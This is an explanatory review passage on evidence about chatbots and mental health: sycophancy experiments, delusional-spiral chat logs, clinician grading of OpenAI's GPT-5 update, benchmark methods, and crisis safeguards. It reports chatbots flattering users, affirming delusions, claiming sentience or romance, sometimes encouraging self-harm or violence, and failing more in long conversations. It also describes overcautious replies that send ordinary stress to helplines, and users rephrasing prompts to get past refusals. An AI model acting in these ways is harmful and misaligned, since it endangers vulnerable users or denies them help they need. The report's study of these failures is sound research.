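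The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table uses seven-point scales to compare people who got endorsement with people who got criticism.

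| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, though still present, when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Yet people rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice. Training on ratings like these could make a model more flattering, as the reward formula in the previous section shows.

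Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm can also make it agree more. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, however, the effect on people's judgement depended on whether the reply took the user's side, and neither a warm tone nor the label "AI" changed it. Developers therefore have good reason to work on the substance of advice, and little reason to expect a colder tone or a disclaimer to solve the problem.

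The experiments compared endorsement only with criticism, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. The researchers measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not whether they later apologised. The disputes were everyday ones, so the results cannot show whether flattery deepens a delusion.

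### Evidence of benefit

Other trials have found that chatbots help people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes one by Heinz and colleagues in which US adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used Therabot, a generative chatbot designed for therapy. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list.

This design includes a group without the chatbot, which the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, so some of the difference may come from attention and hope. The trial supports building carefully designed tools for people with these conditions, but it doesn't show whether a general assistant is safe or helpful for someone who confides in it at night without supervision.

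De Freitas and colleagues found, mainly in short-term studies, that companion chatbots can also make people feel less lonely. Kirk and colleagues mention reports that chatbots have eased some users' suicidal thoughts. If those reports are right, a safeguard that shuts down every conversation about suicide could deprive some users of that help.

The lack of lasting benefit in Kirk and colleagues' trial does not rule out short-term relief. A chat may comfort someone for an hour without changing how they score on a questionnaire about their life a month later. That hour still has value, provided the person does not give up something better for it, such as sleep or an evening with a friend. No trial described here randomly assigned very isolated people to have a companion chatbot or none for a year, so it remains unknown whether the long-term benefits outweigh the harms for the users with the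 most to gain.

### Changes over a year

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They asked how much the chatbot had become part of daily life, whether people used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. People who scored high on any of these tended to score high again a year later, and those with high scores at the second survey had lower well-being.

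Less contact with other people accounted for most of this link. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were weak. Because the researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, they cannot tell whether chatbots displaced friends or whether people who had lost friends turned to chatbots. The study also lost almost two thirds of its original participants.

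Zhao and colleagues' trial makes it more plausible that AI use displaces time with other people, since participants saw others more after losing access to AI. But they had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the trial does not show whether the same happens with Character.AI.

There is also evidence that distress comes before dependence on chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Huang and others (not the EUDAIMONIA team) that followed 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later levels of either. The adolescents seemed to be using chatbots to escape from problems they already had.

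In the Character.AI study, the people who used the chatbot most intensively at the start were the most likely to be using it a year later. A product team that measures success by retention would therefore count them as a success even if their well-being was low. The study could help a company decide which users to ask about their lives outside the app, but it does not show whether restricting their use would help them or remove one of their few sources of comfort.

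### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other over a long exchange. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from 19 people. The researchers advertised for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and journalists referred some people they had interviewed. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

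About half of the users developed grand scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. Some came to believe they had supernatural powers or were under surveillance. One person died by suicide. Most of the conversations that the team could match to a model involved GPT-4o.

The researchers had a language model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The model labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In 37.5% of all chatbot messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages.

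Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages about harming others, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and 33.3% in another.

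The logs are good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond this way to people who are very unwell. They cannot show how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for people who had already come to harm. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that many people receive the same praise and claims of sentience without becoming deluded, or that some of these users would have become unwell without a chatbot. The labelling was also imperfect. The language model agreed with the majority of human labellers on 77.9% of the messages they checked.

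These findings still give a developer reasonable grounds to stop a chatbot from claiming to be sentient or in love, and to check that its crisis responses still work in long conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since replayed parts of 18 users' logs to newer models, which tests how the models behave but not how that behaviour affects people. A developer can't determine from either study how many delusions a particular change would prevent.

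### Clinical case reports

Clinicians can provide a diagnosis, a medical history and an account from someone who has examined the patient, which chat logs usually lack. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites two such sources. Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. Pierre and colleagues described one person's delusional experience with a chatbot in detail.

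A case report may show that someone used a chatbot heavily and then became psychotic. But people entering a manic or psychotic episode often sleep less, withdraw from others and become absorbed in new ideas, any of which could lead them to spend more time with a chatbot. Heavy use may therefore be an early sign of the illness as well as something that worsens it. Case notes can also omit chatbot use, since a doctor may not ask about it and the patient may not mention it.

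News coverage is an even poorer guide to frequency. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 articles that covered only 36 cases, so counting articles would have roughly doubled the apparent number. Developers can use these cases, like the deaths alleged in lawsuits, to decide which kinds of conversation to test, but not to compare the rate of harm between two versions of a model.

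### Which harms are documented

In a review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, Diel and colleagues sorted 119 articles on harm by subject and type of evidence.

| Subject | Articles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of risks | 32 | Argument and opinion, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested chatbots on written examples or benchmarks |
| Overreliance for thinking tasks | 15 | Interviews, correlations and 3 experiments |
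| Dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at a single point in time, 1 experiment |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 | 6 theoretical articles and 1 test of chatbot replies |

The best-supported harm comes from having chatbots do mental work and has little to do with emotional support. In experiments, people who used chatbots this way did worse on later tasks, although the results for critical thinking were mixed. The review documents a consistent link between dependence and loneliness, depression and anxiety, but does not establish which causes which. Chatbots clearly can give inappropriate replies to people in crisis, but how often those replies make someone worse is unknown, since users may ignore them.

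The idea that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis is the least tested claim about harm to users. The proposed mechanisms are plausible: a chatbot may validate a delusion, keep someone awake or replace friends who would have questioned the belief. But the articles in the review contain almost no patient data to test these mechanisms.

Diel and colleagues excluded research on benefits from their review, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They did not assess the quality of the studies, and they report finding no randomised trials even though they discuss the one by OpenAI and MIT. They also found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy measured people's judgement of a dispute, not their mental health.

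Researchers also lack agreed ways to measure harm. Torous notes in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that there is no standard list of harms caused by AI. Many dependence questionnaires are adapted from ones about smartphones or social media, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. On one of them, 76% of 1,000 users counted as mildly or moderately dependent, but that figure may be largely a result of how the questionnaire was designed.

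Better trials could settle some of these questions, such as whether limiting use reduces loneliness. For psychosis and suicide, the most informative trial would often be unethical, because researchers cannot knowingly give a deluded person a chatbot that agrees with the delusion. Developers will have to choose safeguards for these users based on weaker evidence, and the lack of a trial showing harm does not show that a model is safe for them.

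## How clinicians define and grade acceptable responses

Few trials have tested how a chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal or psychotic, so developers ask clinicians. Psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors know what people in these states tend to say and how they react to different answers, but most of that experience comes from treating patients in person. A clinician who calls a chatbot's reply good is predicting that it would help, usually without having seen how it affected anyone.

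The best-documented example is OpenAI's 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company drew on its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety, and giving general advice.

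### From a list of harms to a written guide

OpenAI says it follows a five-step process for each risk. Staff map the kinds of harm that could occur, then look for them in tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the resulting definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrains the model and changes the product, and measures again to see whether the changes worked.

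In this account, outside clinicians review the definitions after the company has drafted them. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with its decision to start with psychosis and mania. But reviewers can correct a listed category more easily than they can notice a missing one, so it matters how early they see the list. For example, an eating disorder specialist who joined at the first step might have argued for a separate eating disorder category.

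The behaviour taxonomy has to express clinical ideas in terms a reader can judge from text alone. A message about enjoying an evening chat would presumably count as healthy use, while one saying the user no longer answers friends because the chatbot is better company would count as a sign of emotional reliance. The mental health taxonomy also covers signs milder than psychosis or mania, such as an isolated delusion.

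OpenAI made some of these goals more explicit in its Model Spec, including that the model should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with distress. But this guidance does not cover how to disagree with a frightened person without driving them away. Clinicians can fill that gap by writing ideal replies, which give the model examples to learn from and graders something to compare its replies with.

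Clinicians could still disagree about the replies OpenAI published to illustrate the update. In one example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A therapist might well ask the same question, since the answer could reveal a fear of being judged. But the question also invites another message, and a clinician worried about reliance on AI might prefer a reply that ended by suggesting a call to a friend.

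The reply about aircraft that steal thoughts is harder to grade. Believing that an outside force is inserting thoughts into one's mind is a well-known symptom of psychosis. The model links the feeling to stress and anxiety and suggests several people to talk to, including a doctor if the thoughts keep frightening the user. One clinician could approve of this as a gentle way to keep a terrified person listening, while another could object that it plays down a possible emergency and should have urged the user to see a doctor that day.

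### The clinicians' ratings

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations and compared the new GPT-5 with earlier models. The table shows how the new GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Sample size | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

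The three samples add up to 1,814, so they seem to count individual replies. The percentages are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a fall of 39% could mean that undesired replies dropped from 60% to 37% or from 10% to 6%. Whatever the starting rate, the new model gave about 61 undesired replies in these mental health conversations for every 100 from GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not publish margins of error either, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that each model wrote half of the 677 replies and that clinicians judged 50% of GPT-4o's undesirable. A 39% fall in that rate would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 50%. The overall improvement would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between the three topics could easily be. If GPT-4o's failure rate was lower than 50%, the interval would be wider.

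Using GPT-4o as the comparison also makes it harder to tell how much the update itself improved responses. GPT-5 had already replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, so some of the improvement may have come from that change rather than from the work with clinicians. OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had produced each reply. Raters who know might favour the newer model without meaning to.

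### The automated scores

OpenAI also used language models to grade the replies, comparing the October model with the August version of GPT-5. Each test contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Test | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's announcement described these percentages as the share of replies that complied with desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance, apart from rounding, but defines them as the share of replies that contained nothing its policies disallow, which is a lower standard. A vague reply that tells a frightened user to take care and then changes the subject might break no rule, but few clinicians would call it ideal.

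The addendum also divides self-harm into two tests. The score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on users' intent to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on self-harm instructions. The August model started much higher on these tests than on delusions, probably because OpenAI had already been working on suicide and self-harm for some time.

The automated scores improved most where clinicians saw the least improvement. On mental health, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, while clinicians reported a drop of 39%. On suicide and self-harm, the drops were closer, at 61% for the automated scores and 52% for clinicians. The automated and clinician comparisons used different older models, so these gaps don't prove that the automated judge was too generous. The 92% pass rate on mental health comes from the automated judge and is not the share of replies that clinicians approved.

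### Why a hard test can mislead

OpenAI built the new tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the 8% failure rate on the mental health test does not indicate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

In a hypothetical case, one in fifty conversations about mental health is as hard as those in the test, and the model fails 8% of these but only 0.5% of the others. Its overall failure rate would be 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.65%. The true rate could be higher or lower, and a developer has to sample real conversations to estimate it. OpenAI did this separately when it estimated that failures in live use had fallen by 65% to 80%.

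Testing a new model on conversations that its predecessor failed can also exaggerate the improvement. If two equally good models each fail one difficult conversation in ten at random, the second will pass 90% of the conversations that the first failed, although it is no better. Real failures are less random, because a model tends to fail on the same kinds of message. Even so, some of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from the way OpenAI chose the conversations. Testing both models on new conversations, chosen without regard to how either performed, would remove the problem.

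Another reason to keep the two kinds of evidence apart is that OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. If a taxonomy contains a mistake, the model learns it and the automated judge rewards it. Clinicians can catch the mistake only if they rate replies by their own judgement rather than simply applying the company's guide.

### How much clinicians agree with one another

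OpenAI found that two clinicians agreed in 71% to 77% of cases on whether a reply was desirable, though some agreement would occur even if both had answered at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each marks 60% as undesired. By chance, both would mark a reply as undesired 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and as desired 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so chance agreement (p_e) is 52%. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.46. If they still agree on 74% of replies but each marks 80% as undesired, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to about 0.19.

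| Observed agreement | Kappa if each marks 60% undesired | Kappa if each marks 80% undesired |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The same percentage can therefore reflect moderate agreement or very little. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" but published neither a kappa nor the share of replies that clinicians marked undesired, so readers cannot tell which applies. Lopsided ratings are more likely when a test is full of difficult conversations, especially for an older model that fails many of them.

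Other teams do publish kappa. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested how models affect people's learning, relationships and health. It reports that the majority verdict of its experts matched an automated judge in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the ratings must have been fairly evenly split. However, this kappa measures agreement between people and a machine, and the benchmark covers many subjects besides mental health.

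Clinicians seem to agree more when they answer narrower questions. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) reanalysed ratings from an earlier study in which three clinicians checked replies for five specific features. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.82 on whether a reply named a specific source of help, such as a crisis line, and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the danger. Whether a reply names a source of help is close to a matter of fact, but clinicians have to judge how plainly it must name the risk to count as recognising the danger.

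Training the raters can also help. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, clinicians practised with the scoring guide and compared their judgements before the ratings began. But training can raise agreement just by teaching raters to apply the same rule, even if some of them think it is wrong.

Using several raters reduces careless errors. If every reply had a right answer and each clinician found it independently 85% of the time, two clinicians would agree on about 74% of replies, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. These figures don't apply if clinicians disagree because they learned different approaches. Three therapists trained in the same approach would outvote a fourth trained in another without being more correct, so a developer would learn more from their reasons than from the vote count.

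### Whether to keep talking or refer at once

One of the main questions clinicians can disagree on is what a chatbot should do after someone reveals thoughts of suicide. It could give a crisis line number and stop discussing the subject, which limits the chance of saying something harmful and directs the person to trained people who can assess the danger and send help. Or it could keep talking, so that the person does not feel dismissed when they ask for support.

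Judd and colleagues favour continuing the conversation. Their clinician-created guide lists five features of a good reply: it names the danger, shows empathy, encourages the person to seek support, gives a specific contact, and invites them to say more. A chatbot can therefore refer someone and keep talking in the same reply. It remains unclear which should come first, how often the chatbot should repeat the referral, and whether it should at some point do nothing but urge the person to get help.

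The researchers point out that asking patients about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of research, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. This is a strong argument against a chatbot that stops responding when a user mentions suicide, but a weaker one for long conversations with a chatbot. The evidence comes from clinicians and structured treatments, and a therapist can notice that a patient has stopped answering and call someone.

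Judd and colleagues recruited 40 mental health professionals and three trainees in the United States to see how a chatbot responds in practice. Most had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year. Each played one or more of five fictional clients, putting scripted statements into their own words. Each new statement introduced another risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or an earlier attempt. The participants graded 829 chatbot replies by marking which of the five features appeared in each.

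Researchers tested OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data is public. As risk factors accumulated over a conversation, the model became less likely to invite the person to say more, and it often failed to acknowledge the specific risk. Someone who has just disclosed a past suicide attempt could easily take this as rejection, and people who feel judged may be less willing to ask for help again.

Each message added exactly one risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of conversation length. A model that issues fewer invitations late in any conversation would have produced the same pattern. Comparing these conversations with equally long ones that carried no risk would separate the two effects. The study also covered a single model and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. Because only one participant graded each reply, the study can't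 show how often the 43 participants would have disagreed about the same reply.

Despite these limits, the finding gives developers a reason to grade the invitation to continue talking separately from the referral. A model that gives a helpline number and then changes the subject would get full marks on a test that checks only for the number.

### Turning clinical judgement into a benchmark

Asking clinicians to rate every new model is slow and expensive. A benchmark lets developers reuse clinicians' judgement. Clinicians write down what a good reply to each conversation should contain, and automated judges check new models' replies against those criteria.

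In HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, physicians wrote such lists for 5,000 conversations about health. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, extracted the conversations that concern mental health. A language model made the first selection, and clinicians then checked it in two rounds without knowing how each conversation had been classified. The researchers also mixed in some conversations they knew to be irrelevant, to detect reviewers who approved everything.

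This left 610 conversations, or 12.2% of the total. Because this share is so small, a serious weakness in mental health replies can have little effect on a model's overall HealthBench score. If an update lowered the score for mental health replies by 20 points and changed nothing else, the overall average would fall by only about 2.4 points.

Flathers and colleagues then tested 20 models, using three automated judges from different companies. The best models' scores were statistically indistinguishable, and two models refused to answer a measurable share of the questions. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92, which means that any two judges agreed on which model was better in about 96% or more of the pairs.

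This makes it unlikely that a judge favoured models from its own company. The judges could still be wrong, since three language models can make the same mistakes. A developer could use such a benchmark to spot a weak model, but should not choose between two strong ones based on a difference of a point or two.

In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Earlier tests focused on emergencies and judged replies by broad criteria that their designers had set in advance. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people who are trying to support someone else. These conversations are far more common than emergencies, and a model that treats each one as a crisis can be unhelpful, for example by referring someone who is annoyed with their sister to a helpline.

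*OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short news item written by a language model for the Chinese technology site DoNews, says the benchmark has 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages, with users who include teenagers, adults and carers. Experts from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria, an average of between four and five per conversation. Artificial conversations protect real users' privacy, but they may be tidier than what people in distress type.

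A benchmark can weight some criteria more than others, and small changes in the weights can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a reply gets 5 points for recognising that someone may be suicidal, 4 for giving a crisis contact and 2 for inviting them to keep talking. A reply that recognises the danger and gives a contact earns 9 of the 11 points, or 82%. One that recognises the danger and invites the person to keep talking earns 7, or 64%. If the experts swap the last two weights, the scores swap too. Clinicians who disagree about when to refer someone are therefore also disagreeing about which model is better, and readers can't see that disagreement in a single overall score.

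A single correct reply is harder to define when a benchmark covers more countries and languages. Advice to call a crisis line is useful only where one exists and someone answers, and advice to confide in relatives may be risky for a teenager whose family would punish them. Reporting results by language and type of user would show whether a good average hides poor replies for some groups.

### Who chooses the advisers and what power they have

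Clinicians who advise a developer can improve its models without being independent of it. In its account of the October 2025 update, OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians could block a release, how it chose them or what it paid them. The company published the headline ratings, the range of agreement and sample replies, but not the taxonomies or the individual ratings. An outside psychiatrist could therefore disagree with a sample reply but could not check whether the graders had been too lenient.

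OpenAI also has a smaller advisory group, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI's mental health roadmap*, when OpenAI announced its plan for the council in September 2025, it intended the members to have expertise in mental health and youth development and to help shape safeguards such as parental controls. By then, more than 90 physicians from 30 countries had contributed to OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes the council and the physician network as working closely with the company on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

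This gives advisers useful influence over a product's design, but not authority over its release. A developer could give them more power without handing them the final decision. For example, it could let them publish their objections, or agree before testing begins that a certain share of undesired ratings will delay a launch. Either step would make their advice harder to ignore.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) that it would work with the association, the leading organisation for psychology in the United States. A professional body with its own members and standards is better placed than an individual consultant to criticise a company in public. It also has more of a reputation to lose if people see its involvement as an endorsement of a product.

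Funding can create a more indirect dependence. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offers up to $2 million for independent studies. OpenAI's own team of experts reviewed the more than 1,000 applications. The researchers may report whatever they find, but the company still influences which questions get funding. Funders other than developers can also have an interest in the results. Kivira Health paid for the engineering of *K-Bench*, and some of the benchmark's authors are affiliated with the company. The ESRC Digital Good Network, a research network with British public funding, provided the rest of the money. The paper discloses all of this and lists who did what, so readers can judge the conflict.

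Clinicians can also work with outside evaluators, whose criteria no single developer controls. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define the behaviours for a mental health evaluation that it published in August 2026. The experts came from organisations including Harvard Medical School, Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to their systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic also provided anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for support.

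Transluce still needed the companies' cooperation for that access, so it was not fully independent. But it published a template of the agreements it signed, along with the grading criteria and the transcripts, so a clinician who disagrees with a verdict can read the conversation behind it. Its clinical experts considered half of the 14 behaviours well understood and the other half, including help with creative writing about suicide, more exploratory. The evaluation did not cover Character.AI, the developer of one of the best-known companion products.

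## Safeguards for users in distress and for minors

Written guidelines for a chatbot's replies protect people only if the chatbot follows them when it matters, so developers add other safeguards around the model. Suppose a woman who has just lost her job tells ChatGPT late one night that she doesn't see the point of going on. While the model writes a reply, separate software estimates how serious the conversation is. The app may then switch her to a different model, show her a helpline or, in rare cases, bring in a person. One safeguard can catch what another misses, but they all rely on what she types, which may leave out the worst of her situation.

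### The model's reply

ChatGPT reads a user's message together with the earlier conversation and, if memory is on, some details from past chats. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to answer with empathy. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT should refer them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or an international directory of helplines elsewhere.

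Suicide risk is easier to miss when a user only hints at it. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the US family advocacy group Common Sense Media worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers posed as teenagers with conditions such as depression, eating disorders and psychosis. The chatbots usually responded suitably to short, explicit messages. When symptoms emerged gradually, the chatbots often focused on a physical explanation or a side issue, and kept giving general advice when they should have urged the teenager to get help.

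Undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 52% from GPT-4o to the October 2025 version of GPT-5, which suggests that better training improves this layer. That figure does not measure whether any user acted differently.

### Classifiers and routing

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, for example by scoring how likely a message is to concern self-harm. If the score passes a threshold, the software acts. OpenAI's classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users.

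In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its system had failed to block some replies it should have blocked, usually because the classifier had scored their severity too low. Lowering the threshold would block more of these replies, but it would also interrupt more people who are in no danger, such as a novelist writing about a death or a nurse asking about a patient.

Detection also helps users only if it leads to a response. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports on a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content without intervening. If the allegation is right, the classifier worked, and the failure was in what OpenAI had set up to happen after a message was flagged.

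One safeguard is to switch the conversation to a different model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reported that the company had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. This can help someone who has chosen an older model with weaker training, provided the system detects the danger. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the effect of these switches. A sudden change of tone might also feel like rejection to someone who has been confiding in the first model for an hour.

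### Crisis banners and helplines

A classifier can also make the app show a banner with a helpline. The banner appears outside the model's reply, so the user sees it even if the reply doesn't address the danger. Anthropic's classifier for Claude checks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, including in fiction, and the banner directs users to local services listed by ThroughLine, a company with a directory of helplines in many countries.

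A helpline number is a limited form of help. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that some people avoid helplines because they fear that someone will send the police or commit them to hospital. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one provider personally connects the patient with the next. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found that this worked significantly better than an electronic referral, which is closer to what a helpline banner offers.

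Clinicians write a safety plan with the patient, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the surroundings safer. Telling a user to "call 988" does not amount to such a plan. A chatbot could help someone start one, but it could not check that a friend named in the plan would answer the phone.

Developers can easily count how often a chatbot shows a helpline, but it is much harder to find out whether the person called, got through and felt safer, because all of that happens outside the app. Published referral scores therefore measure only whether the chatbot offered help.

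### Human review and contact with another person

When a conversation shows that a user plans to hurt someone else, OpenAI sends it to trained reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to the police or connected suicidal users directly to human support.

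There is a good clinical reason to be cautious about sending police. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Sending police to all hundred would expose the other 96 or 97 to a frightening visit and, in some communities, a risk of violence. Many of them would still benefit from a call from someone they know, because death is not the only harm worth preventing.

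OpenAI has developed a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. The user must choose someone in advance, which the loneliest users may be unable to do. For teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's, the parent takes this role.

### How other companies' safeguards differ

According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy is for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when a prompt is very likely to concern suicide or self-harm.

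Meta offers a classifier called Llama Guard, which has a category for suicide and self-harm. Developers who build products on Meta's models can choose whether to use it to block replies. Common Sense Media found that the safety systems in Meta's own chatbot regularly failed when teenagers were in crisis and missed clear signs of self-harm.

Character.AI shows a pop-up with a helpline when users mention suicide or self-harm, and it no longer allows open-ended chat for minors. xAI's Grok gives crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on the subject for DeepSeek's chatbot.

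### Why protection weakens in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way these models work suggests several possible causes. A model generates each word based on all the text it is given. After hundreds of messages, the company's instructions are a tiny part of that text, and most of the rest is the user's view of events and the model's own earlier replies. If the model has already agreed several times that a situation is hopeless, agreeing again is the most natural continuation. In a very long chat, the app may also have to drop or condense the oldest messages, which could include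 the first mention of suicide.

Messages that look harmless individually can also indicate danger when read together. A person might mention a breakup, say they have given away a pet, and later ask a question that seems practical. A filter that checks each message separately could pass all three. Some users learn to rephrase a request until the chatbot answers it. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who did this while he was suicidal.

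Even a model that never got worse would fail more often in long conversations, simply because it has more chances to. If each reply has a probability p of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten replies and 63% over a hundred. To keep that chance below 5% over a hundred replies, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 2,000 per reply.

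Anthropic published test results for short and long conversations in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025). The table gives the share of appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Artificial conversation over several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Continuation of a real conversation with an older model | 36% | 70% |

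The two models look almost equally safe on single messages, and the large difference between them appears only in the longer tests. Opus 4.5's fall from 98.6% to 86% could occur even if the model doesn't deteriorate during a chat, because eleven independent replies, each 98.6% reliable, would all be appropriate about 86% of the time. The longer conversations were also harder in other ways. In the third test, Claude had to change course after an older model had handled part of the conversation badly. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the scores are better evidence of the value of long tests than of how the current Claude performs.

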